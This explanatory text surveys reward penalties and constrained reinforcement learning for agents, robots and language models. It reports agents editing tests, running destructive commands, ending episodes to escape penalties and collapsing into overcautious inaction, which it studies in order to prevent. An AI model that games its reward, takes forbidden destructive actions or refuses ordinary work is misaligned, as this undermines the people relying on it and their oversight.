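### Penalising steps when every attempt fails

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies penalties for agents that act on someone's behalf, for example by phoning a bank. These agents should not call outside business hours or keep ringing a person who doesn't answer. An outcome reward doesn't penalize an agent for breaking these limits, and doing so sometimes helps it succeed.

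Their argument starts from the fact that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Let $O$ be the outcome reward of a rollout, $P$ the sum of the rewards and penalties for its individual steps, and $w$ the weight on $P$. If the total is $R = O + wP$, its variance within the group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(P) + 2w\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,P)$$

When every rollout fails or succeeds, $O$ doesn't vary, so the first and last terms are zero and only differences in $P$ can produce learning. This happens at the start of training on a hard task, when the agent always fails, and at the end, when it always succeeds but may still be breaking rules.

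According to Li and Shi, penalties usually supply those differences because programs can check for a bad step more easily than they can detect progress. A simple rule can detect a call made before the agent looked up the customer, but not whether the conversation is going well. Early in training, some rollouts in a group break the rule and others don't, so the penalty separates their rewards.

Suppose four attempted repairs fail, and one of them also edits the tests, which carries a penalty of 1. The scores are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so the advantages are about +0.58 for each attempt that left the tests alone and −1.73 for the one that edited them. Training now discourages the edit, which the outcome reward alone could not do, but it also makes the other three failed repairs more likely.

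The covariance term matters when breaking a rule helps the agent succeed. With a penalty of 1, a success that broke the rule and a failure that kept it both score 0, so a group containing only those two kinds of rollout gives no learning signal. Li and Shi avoid this by using two reward channels. One rewards the whole rollout for its outcome. In the other, a fixed program examines each action and the situation before it, then penalises the tokens of an action that breaks a rule and credits the tokens of an action that meets an obligation, such as making a required check. The method normalises each channel separately before adding them, so neither dominates the other. A successful rollout with one forbidden command still gets credit for its other steps.

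The first tests of this approach used invented system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules required agents to verify a precondition before acting, to read before changing anything, and not to repeat a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained on the outcome alone solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every rollout. With the second channel, violations fell close to zero while success stayed high, in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

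A harder test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which the agent runs real shell commands in a container. The penalty applied to destructive commands such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.66 violations per rollout with the penalty and 3.71 without it, over five training runs. Agents trained with the penalty also issued about 13 productive commands per rollout, compared with about 4 without it, so the drop in violations was not due to doing less.

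Both versions failed most of the tasks, however. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The experiment shows that a penalty can change an agent's behavior when the outcome reward gives it almost nothing to learn from, but not whether a capable agent would keep its success rate under the same penalty.

### The inaction trap

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing useful, a state known as the inaction trap. Li and Shi give four rules for designing penalties that don't lead there:

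1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes tries the compliant action, and that it cannot fake compliance.

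An invented example shows why these rules depend on each other. An agent solves a task 10% of the time, whether or not it is careful, and receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds. Violating a constraint subtracts 0.5. A careless attempt always violates the constraint, while a careful attempt violates it 10% of the time and otherwise earns any credit offered.

| Behaviour | Penalty alone | Outcome and penalty | Outcome, penalty and a credit of 0.2 |
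|---|---|---|---|
| Careless attempt | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Careful attempt | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doing nothing is best under the penalty alone. The outcome reward makes careful work better than idleness, but only by 0.05, and the credit widens the gap. But these rewards don't help if the agent never tries being careful, because training then compares only careless attempts with idleness, and idleness scores higher in every column. Li and Shi therefore add a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour at the start.

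The example also shows that the second rule is not sufficient. If the task were harder and careful attempts succeeded 2% of the time, their average reward from the outcome and penalty terms would be −0.03, and doing nothing would again score higher. The largest penalty that still leaves attempts worthwhile depends on how often the agent succeeds, so a weight that works late in training may prevent learning at the start.

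To test the trap, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step of a proof. They compared five reward signals, with three runs of each. A penalty for faulty steps alone reduced success to essentially zero in all three runs. The three signals without penalties all kept working. When the penalty was combined with a credit for progress, two runs collapsed and the third reached perfect success. The results varied so much that Li and Shi report only which signals kept working.

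They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on an airline customer-service benchmark. General rules about checking before acting led the agent to stop making any risky calls, and training collapsed within a few updates. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this problem. However, these rules specified only which changes were permitted, not which of them the customer wanted, and on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

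Having a language model judge compliance could cover such cases, but in another customer-service experiment it worked less well as a training penalty than a fixed program. The judge, which was the policy's own model, caught every violation that the program caught, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. Training with the judge still left 0.94 violations per rollout and no successes, compared with 0.38 violations and 33% success with the program. Li and Shi blame the roughly 6% of reports that were false alarms, because a frozen copy of the judge failed in the same way. The 33% is uncertain because it comes from only three runs, and their standard deviation of 0.47 is what one fully successful run and two complete failures would produce.

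### Credit for progress in practice

The per-action channel can also reward progress on the task itself. In Lean, the proof checker reports how many goals remain, and Li and Shi rewarded the agent each time that number fell. Two failed proofs could then get different rewards if one got further.

The credit made learning faster and more stable on a set of algebra theorems, though training with either reward eventually reached nearly perfect success. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training iterations with the credit and 7.0 with the outcome reward alone. One of the five outcome-only runs broke down, and none of the five with the credit did. A 30-billion-parameter model took 5.4 iterations with the credit and 8.5 with the outcome reward alone, but three of the five outcome-only runs broke down. A more conservative optimiser kept all five stable but took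 19.2 iterations.

A single early run showed a speed-up of 2.4 times, but repeating it with identical settings reversed the result, so Li and Shi dropped that figure and relied on the repeated runs. This reversal is a good reason to distrust other claims about shaping that rest on one run.

In software repair, the same idea gave no signal. The natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that now pass, but two-thirds of the 48 bugs examined had only one failing test, so there was no partial progress to reward. On the remaining bugs, a 30-billion-parameter model passed none of the tests in 156 attempts. A designer can detect this problem with little compute by running the untrained model a few times and checking whether the progress measure ever varies within a group.

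An agent also can't learn from rewards for an action it never tries. In one invented task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write appeared to succeed but did nothing. Every method based only on rewards failed completely, because the agent never opened the access file and so never earned credit for doing so. A single demonstration raised success on new cases to 100%.

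Li and Shi call their progress credit a potential, but it lacks the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved. The agent receives credit when the number of remaining goals falls, and they describe no matching penalty when the number rises. An agent that could split one goal into several easy ones might therefore receive credit for solving each. The bicycle's progress reward also lacked a matching penalty. In a series of file-handling tasks, keeping the credits for following rules after the agent had mastered the task produced overcautious, bloated rollouts, and phasing out those credits prevented this. Phasing out the proof credit made no clear difference, probably because finishing the proof was the surest way to earn it.

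All of these experiments used small models, hand-written rules and stand-ins for the phone calls that motivated the work. Li works at Pine AI, which makes an assistant that places such calls. According to the paper, Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, did the planning, coding, experiments and writing, while Li and Shi directed and reviewed the work by voice. One results figure has three runs in its heading but five in its caption, which suggests loose checking. The code is public, so other researchers can test the claims, and they should before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

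### When ending early cancels a penalty

An agent that is penalized at every step can reduce its losses by ending the rollout. Suppose that at each step a robot receives a task reward of 0.2 and a power penalty of 1.0. Ten more steps would lower its return by 8, while falling immediately would not lower it at all if a fall ends the rollout. Early in training, when the robot receives little task reward, falling may be the best behavior it has learned.

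In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk under lunar gravity and bring the tip of its arm to a chosen position and angle. They used a form of constrained optimisation in which a robot that exceeds a limit, for example on the force in its joints, loses a fraction $\delta$ of its reward from that step onwards. The fraction grows with the size of the violation and reaches 1 for violations that must never happen.

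Now write the reward at a step as $r = r^+ - \lambda\psi$, where $r^+$ is the task reward, $\psi$ is a quantity the designer wants to keep low, such as power, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The agent receives

$$(1-\delta)\,r = (1-\delta)\,r^+ - \lambda(1-\delta)\,\psi$$

A violation therefore reduces the power penalty by the same fraction as the task reward. This is a problem because power and joint force tend to rise together, so the penalty shrinks just when the robot uses too much power. At $\delta = 1$ the penalty disappears.

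Whether the robot gains from a violation depends on the reward still to come. If $V_t$ is the value of that reward from step $t$ onwards, then

$$V_t = (1-\delta_t)\,\big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}\big)$$

Raising $\delta_t$ increases $V_t$ exactly when the expression in the large brackets is negative. If a robot's expected loss is 8, a violation that sets $\delta_t$ to 0.25 reduces the loss to 6, and a violation that sets $\delta_t$ to 1 reduces it to 0.

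Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues removed this incentive by making every term positive. Instead of penalizing power use, they reward the robot for using little power, through a term $e^{-\psi/\mu}$, where $\mu$ sets the scale. The term is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as power rises. They rewrote their terms for smooth movement and stability similarly. Since no reward can be negative, the robot can never benefit from cutting off its reward.

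The positive form ensures only that a violation can't increase the reward. It doesn't restore the incentive to save power during a violation, because the factor $1-\delta$ shrinks the reward for low power just as it shrank the penalty for high power.

As noted earlier, a bonus for keeping a limit and a penalty for breaking it can be interchangeable, but this requires the constant difference between them to add the same total to every rollout. If the constant applies at every step and the agent can influence the number of steps, a penalty encourages it to stop and a bonus encourages it to continue. In a task that ends on success, for example, an agent with generous bonuses for smooth movement may put off finishing. The lunar robot could not gain this way because each of its rollouts lasted ten seconds whether or not it reached the target.

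Positive terms can still reward a robot for standing still. With the weights used in the lunar study, the terms for power, smoothness and stability gave at most 1.55 per second, and a robot could get much of that without moving. Accurate positioning gave up to 5.0 per second, so the robot still had a good reason to move. On easy ground, the trained robot came within 3.22 cm of its target on average. These results come from simulation, and none of the comparison policies replaced the positive terms with penalties, so the only support for choosing positive terms over penalties is algebraic.

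### When a length penalty destroys accuracy

Language models can fail in a similar way when designers penalize long answers. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers and various rewards for brevity. Several of these rewards made the model's answers much shorter and then severely reduced its accuracy, even though correct answers still earned the full outcome reward.

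The basic reward gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. Some versions added a length term for wrong answers, with different weights, and another penalized all answers for their length. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, after 1,200 training steps (1,000 for the reward based on accuracy alone).

| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
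| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Accuracy alone | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Same bonus, length term on wrong answers, weight 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| Same bonus, length term on wrong answers, weight 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| Same bonus, length term on wrong answers, weight 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |
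| Length penalty of up to 0.3 on all answers | 68.0% | 561 |
| Adaptive bonus for correct answers | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Even a length-penalty weight of 0.01 caused a collapse. When all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and normalisation cancels the weight. For example, a group might contain two wrong answers that use 1,000 and 1,100 tokens of an 8,192-token limit. If the penalty is 0.01 times the fraction of the limit used, their rewards are about −0.0012 and −0.0013, but their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then favours the shorter wrong answer as strongly as it would favour a correct answer over a wrong one.

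Groups that mix right and wrong answers also push in the same direction, but more weakly. As answers get shorter, the model has less room to reason and makes more mistakes, which can produce more groups in which every answer is wrong and rewards differ only by length.

The problem is that the push towards shorter answers doesn't weaken as the differences in length become trivial. Lee and colleagues claim that the advantages grow without limit as the answers in a group approach the same length, but their formula contradicts this. In a group of two, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the lengths are equal, and in a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 4.

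The paper also makes a mistake in presenting its small weights. As printed, the length term penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, but the explanation and the proof rely on the opposite. The main finding doesn't depend on this misprint, because the version that penalizes all answers also collapsed, and its formula doesn't have the error. In the wider comparison, all eight methods that applied a continuous length penalty to wrong answers collapsed.

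One way to avoid new shortcuts is to reward brevity only in correct answers. Wrong answers then score the same whatever their length, so a group with only wrong answers creates no pressure to be brief. Fixed length thresholds are also safer than continuous penalties, because answers on the same side of the threshold get the same reward. LASER combines both approaches by giving a bonus to correct answers within a target length.

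But a group in which every answer is correct has the same weakness, since only length distinguishes the answers. In one of the two runs with a fixed bonus for correct answers, the model kept shortening its answers until it could no longer solve the problems. Lee and colleagues therefore made the bonus adaptive. They replaced the fixed length limit with a budget of 85% of the recent average length of correct answers. The weight on brevity started at 0.02 and rose by 2% at each update while accuracy held steady, but fell by 5% when accuracy dropped by two percentage points or more over the last 100 steps.

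This version cut the average length by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy overall, but on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, where long reasoning mattered most, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. The fixed bonus worked in one run and failed in another, so showing that the adaptive version reliably prevents collapse would take many runs. Each run took about 48 hours on a graphics processor, and Lee and colleagues could not do enough of them to estimate how often the fixed bonus fails.

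## When should a requirement be a constraint instead of a weighted penalty?

Constrained reinforcement learning generalizes the approach of the adaptive brevity bonus, whose weight changed during training to protect accuracy. The designer sets a limit, such as an average of one risky command per rollout, and training adjusts the penalty weight until the policy stays within that limit. If the designer instead fixes the weight, they learn only after training how many risky commands remain.

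### From a limit to a multiplier

Researchers call the formal version a constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, the program records a second number at every step, the cost, and the designer sets a budget $d$ for its total:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its average total cost per rollout. A designer with several limits gives each its own cost and budget.

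The usual way to solve this problem introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that training adjusts and that never drops below zero. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big) \right]$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers the expression without limit, so the policy can't be the maximum. If a policy stays within the budget, the lowest value is its return. The best policy under this formula therefore has the highest return among those that stay within the budget.

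Training approximates the formula by changing the policy and the multiplier in turn. One round goes like this:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of tasks, and record the reward and the cost of each rollout separately.
2. Average the costs to get an estimate $\hat J_C$.
3. For each action, estimate how much more reward and how much more cost it brought than expected, and combine the two as $A = A_R - \lambda A_C$.
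4. Update the policy with $A$, exactly as in ordinary training.
5. Update the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

If the average cost is 3, the budget is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2. It falls when the cost is below the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

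If a GRPO program subtracts the cost times the multiplier $\lambda$ from the task reward before normalising, the normalisation cancels $\lambda$ in any group whose rollouts all earn the same task reward, just as it cancelled the small weights on length. Normalising reward and cost separately, as Li and Shi did, preserves the multiplier's effect.

### Why a fixed weight can miss the budget

Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. The fast way earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and the slow way earns 6 at a cost of 0. The designer can accept an average cost of 1.

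| Fixed weight on cost | Score of fast way | Score of slow way | What training selects | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 6 | Fast | 4 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 6 | Fast | 4 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6 | Either, or any mixture | 0 to 4 |
| 1.1 | 5.6 | 6 | Slow | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 6 | Slow | 0 |

Any weight below 1 produces a policy whose average cost is four times the budget, and any weight above 1 produces one that uses none of the budget. The best policy within the budget works fast in 25% of rollouts and slowly in the other 75%. Its average reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, and its average cost is exactly 1. At a weight of 1, every mixture of fast and slow work scores the same, so the weighted reward doesn't favour this one. This is an example of Skalse and Abate's finding that no fixed weight can express some limits.

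The tipping point of 1 is the reward gained per unit of extra cost, (10 − 6) / (4 − 0). To set the weight correctly, a designer would have to know the rewards and costs of policies that training has not found yet. If the fast way earned 14 instead, the tipping point would move to 2, and fast work would become optimal under a weight of 1.5, where slow work was optimal before. A budget of 1 would still give the 25/75 mixture. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because no simple relation links a weight to the behaviour it produces.

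A weight is the better choice when the designer knows how much a violation should count against task reward but has no particular limit in mind. If each unit of cost does 0.5 units of damage, the fast way is worth 8 after damage and the mixture only 6.5, so a budget of 1 loses value. A weight often suits computing time, since an operator knows what a token costs and would pay for a long answer that is worth it. A constraint is better for motor torque or harmful replies, because engineers can say what level is acceptable but not how much task reward one unit is worth.

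A KL penalty softens the all-or-nothing choice in the example. If the reference model uses both ways equally often and the KL penalty has weight 1, the odds of working fast under a fixed cost weight $w$ are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{4(1-w)}$$

A weight of about 1.27 then gives exactly 25% fast work. So in language-model training, a fixed weight that hits the budget often exists, and the difficulty is finding it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to steer a frozen model while it generates text. With the KL term included, the problem reduces to a convex search for one number, the multiplier. The result satisfies the average-cost limit when the method chooses among complete responses, but steering token by token is only a heuristic.

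### Why multipliers oscillate

Suppose the multiplier in the example starts at 0.05 with a step size of 0.1, and the policy immediately switches to whichever way of working currently scores higher. Fast work is 3 over budget, so each fast round raises the multiplier by 0.3. Slow work is 1 under budget, so each slow round lowers it by 0.1.

| Round | Multiplier | Policy | Cost | Change in multiplier |
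|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.35 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.65 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.95 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 1.25 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 1.15 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 1.05 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0.95 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |

From round 4 onwards, training repeats a cycle of one fast round and three slow ones. Averaged over the cycle, the reward is 7 and the cost is 1, which is the constrained optimum. But no single policy in the cycle achieves this optimum, and stopping training leaves a policy with a cost of either 4 or 0.

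Real policies change gradually, but they can still oscillate. Let $p$ be the share of fast work, $x = 4p - 1$ the amount over budget, and $y = \lambda - 1$ the multiplier's distance from its correct value. If both $p$ and $\lambda$ follow their gradients in small steps, at rates $a$ and $b$, then

$$\dot x = -16a\,y, \qquad \dot y = b\,x$$

These are the equations of a weight on a frictionless spring. The multiplier rises as long as the policy exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the policy comes back within the limit, which makes the policy overshoot.

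*Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers a remedy that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, borrowed from the PID controllers that regulate industrial machinery. The ordinary update only adds up past overruns, while theirs also responds to the size of the current overrun and to how quickly the cost is changing. In the equations above, using $\lambda + Kx$ as the penalty weight instead of $\lambda$ adds a term $-16aKx$ to $\dot x$, which damps the swings like friction.

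Augmented Lagrangian methods get a similar effect by adding a penalty on the square of the overrun. *CSPO* (2026) warns that these methods use one number to set both the strength of that penalty and the growth of the multiplier, which can itself cause runaway multipliers and oscillation in deep reinforcement learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) increases this number only while violations remain large, and caps it. Its multiplier also varies by situation, because the limit applies to each one separately.

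Oscillation weakens the theoretical guarantees. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, cite a proof that applies to the average over all the policies visited in training. After $K$ updates, the bound on the constraint violation shrinks like $1/K^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that nobody can average the parameters of a large model. An operator could instead save several checkpoints and pick one at random for each task, but they would have to keep several large models in service, some of which violate the constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates so that the final policy converges, not just the average.

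### When the multiplier leads to the right answer

For each value of the multiplier $\lambda$, the expression $J - \lambda(J_C - d)$ has a maximum. In the example, fast work gives $10 - 3\lambda$ and slow work gives $6 + \lambda$, so the maximum is the larger of the two. It is never lower than the best return within the budget. At $\lambda = 1$ it reaches its lowest value, 7, which equals that best return. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest value and the best return, and here it is zero.

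The gap is zero only because the agent can choose at random between ways of working. If it always had to work the same way, the best return within the budget would be 6, from slow work. The lowest point would still be 7, leaving a gap of 1.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, under three conditions:

- All rewards and costs are bounded.
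- At least one policy meets every limit with room to spare, which mathematicians call Slater's condition.
- The policy may be any stochastic policy.

The result is surprising because return is not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property often have a gap. The proof relies on return and cost both being weighted sums of a policy's visit counts. For any point between the visit counts of two policies, some third policy has exactly those counts, so its return and cost lie at the same point between theirs. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget. In the example, it is the straight line $6 + d$ for budgets $d$ from 0 to 4.

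The result holds approximately for neural networks, even though they can't represent every policy. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\varepsilon$ in every situation, its visit counts, scaled to sum to 1, differ from the target's by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The remaining gap shrinks toward zero as the approximation improves.

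*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this theorem makes a constrained problem look no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the search for the right multipliers. But the right multiplier doesn't always identify the right policy. In the example, every mixture scores 7 at $\lambda = 1$, including working fast all the time. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy for each multiplier, which no one can guarantee for a large network.

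The second condition matters in practice. If the slow way had a cost of 2 instead of 0, no policy could meet the budget of 1, and the multiplier would rise at every update until the task reward hardly mattered. Implementations often cap the multiplier for this reason. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, does this. Once the multiplier reaches the cap, it acts as a fixed penalty. A steadily rising multiplier is a sign that the budget may be impossible to meet.

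### What each method guarantees

Designers can also enforce limits without a multiplier, and the methods differ in what they promise and when.

| Method | What it guarantees | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No particular budget | None, even on average |
| Adaptive multiplier | Cost within budget if training converges | Average over rollouts, after training |
| Constrained policy update | Cost near the budget after each update, if the estimates are accurate | Average over rollouts, during and after training |
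| Termination on violation | Loss of future reward after a violation, but no limit on how often violations happen | Incentive in every rollout, during training |
| Blocking the action | The forbidden action never takes effect, if the program recognises it | Every step, during and after training |

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that good coefficients for a fixed penalty are hard to find and don't guarantee that a policy meets its limits. A reward derived from a Lagrangian can still be a fixed penalty. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its reward this way but keeps the multipliers fixed, and states that it does not solve a constrained problem.

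Pandit and colleagues use a fixed weight in a way that does enforce a budget. They penalise only the overrun of the average cost:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi) - d,\ 0\big)$$

In the fast/slow example, any weight above 1 now leads to the 25/75 mixture, because cost is penalized only beyond the budget, where the penalty outweighs the extra reward. They prove that the best policy under this formula exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward. This bound is correct for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, but their statement also allows negative rewards, which require twice the weight. Their experiments use a moderate weight and no estimate of $R_{\max}$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the trained models stay within $\varepsilon$ of the budget.

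**Adaptive multiplier.** RCPO (reward constrained policy optimization) and PPO-Lagrangian both follow the training loop described above. They are easy to add to existing code, but the policy may far exceed the budget while the multiplier is still adjusting, which matters much more on a live system than in a simulator.

**Constrained policy update.** CPO (constrained policy optimization) checks the limit before each update. It looks for the best new policy close to the current policy $\pi_i$ for which

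$$J_C(\pi_i) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_i}(s,a)\big] \le d$$

The left side estimates the new policy's cost from the old policy's cost and the expected extra cost of the new actions. The estimate is reliable only for small policy changes, so CPO also limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies. CPO's main drawback is that it needs second derivatives, which make it harder to implement and slower to run.

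**Termination on violation.** The lunar robot's loss of a fraction $\delta$ of its reward after a violation comes from Constraints as Terminations, a method that Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues took from Chane-Sane and colleagues. The fraction is

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\ \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

For limit $i$, $c_i^+$ is the size of the current violation, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running estimate of the largest violation seen in training, and $p_i^{\max}$ is a ceiling the designer chooses. Because the formula takes the maximum, breaking several limits at once has the same effect as breaking only the worst one.

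The ceiling was 1 for falls, excessive foot impacts and contact by any part other than the feet. For softer limits, such as walking speed, the ceiling rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. At $\delta = 0.25$, a violation still gives a net gain if it raises the remaining reward by more than a third. This assumes positive rewards, since termination can otherwise cancel penalties. Soft limits are therefore strong preferences, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues expect some violations to remain after training.

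A constraint can be enforced by blocking actions that would violate it. One version in the heating and cooling study uses a model to predict which actions will meet the service requirement, and replaces any other action with a permitted one before it takes effect. The reward stays the same. For a coding agent, the equivalent is to make protected files read-only, whereas a veto would let the agent delete them and then cancel the reward.

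Blocking is the only method in the table that covers individual steps, but it depends on recognising the bad action in advance. That is easy for a write to a protected file but hard for a script whose effects depend on its input. Blocking may also leave the policy unchanged. If the agent earns the same reward whether it proposes a forbidden action or the permitted replacement, the reward gives it no incentive to stop proposing the forbidden one, so removing the block later could be dangerous.

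### Evidence from walking robots

Engineers who train walking robots often use more than ten reward terms and spend months tuning the weights. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept only three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly, and turned everything else into constraints.

Some of the limits cap the probability of an event. For example, the cost is 1 when any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground and 0 otherwise, so the average cost per step is the probability of such contact. For joint limits, the cost is the fraction of joints outside their permitted range. Other limits cap the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast a foot slides while touching the ground. Dividing a per-step limit $D$ by $1-\gamma$ gives the budget for the discounted total. With $\gamma = 0.99$,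 a limit of 1% per step becomes a budget of 1.

They avoided multipliers, which they considered too sensitive to their settings, and used a logarithmic barrier:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_k \log\big(d_k - J_{C_k}(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget, so the policy keeps its cost just under the budget. In the fast/slow example, $t = 10$ gives 22.5% fast work, with a cost of 0.9 and a reward of 6.9. Unlike a fixed weight, the barrier produces a mixture of fast and slow work, and nothing needs to be adjusted during training.

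The logarithm is undefined when a policy exceeds a cost limit, as an untrained policy usually does. Kim and colleagues therefore temporarily raised each limit to slightly above the policy's current cost and lowered it as the policy improved. They also trained one shared network to predict all the costs, because a separate network for each limit would have required a lot of computation.

The method produced controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, which crossed difficult terrain in simulation and in the real world. Only the weight on torque needed adjusting for each robot, starting from a value scaled to its mass. The designers still had to choose the limits and plan the timing of the gait. But thresholds in metres or metres per second are easier to judge than relative weights, and a program can read some of them from the robot's specification file.

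In the more recent lunar study, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues measured what the limits contributed. They trained one policy with all the limits and another without the soft ones, then ran 5,000 simulated robots for ten seconds on easy, rough ground. The table shows how much of that time each policy spent violating the limits.

| Limit | All limits | No soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
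| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Walking speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Stumbling | 0% | 3.42% |
| Foot slippage | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The walking-speed violations come from a conflict in the task. Targets could be 2.5 metres away, the speed limit was 0.25 metres per second and a rollout lasted ten seconds, so the robot could reach the farthest targets only by moving at the limit the whole time. On hard hills, the rate of walking-speed violations rose to 15.14%. Removing only the posture limit raised the rate of posture violations to 52.91% but barely changed most of the other violation rates, which suggests that designers can add or drop a limit without retuning the rest.

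The policy with all the limits never broke a hard limit in 5,000 rollouts. By the rule of three, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.06% per rollout under the same conditions. The figures measure how long a violation lasted but not how severe it was.

### Evidence from language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained optimisation to chatbots, where helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Crowdworkers judged the two qualities separately and agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall judgement. A reward model was then trained on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the safety judgements.

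Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily ensure that, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier during training. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 2.45% of responses harmful, down from 53.08% for the original 7-billion-parameter model, and also found the model more helpful. Each round used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who attacked the model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone.

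Comparing the multiplier with fixed weights isolates its effect better. Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Training with the extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier when GPT-4 judged the responses. But the seven weights were widely spaced, so another fixed weight might have done as well. Their training also included a KL penalty, and a suitable fixed weight often exists when there is one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a multiplier removes the need to search for a weight than that it reaches policies a fixed weight can't.

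Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model itself rated harmless replies as unsafe, including one that advised calling a locksmith and a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". They blame the training method. With $k$ responses to a prompt, the cost model learns from $k$ labels of safe or unsafe but from $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons of which response is worse. Five responses give five labels and ten comparisons, so a harmless response can get an unsafe score just because the others are even safer.

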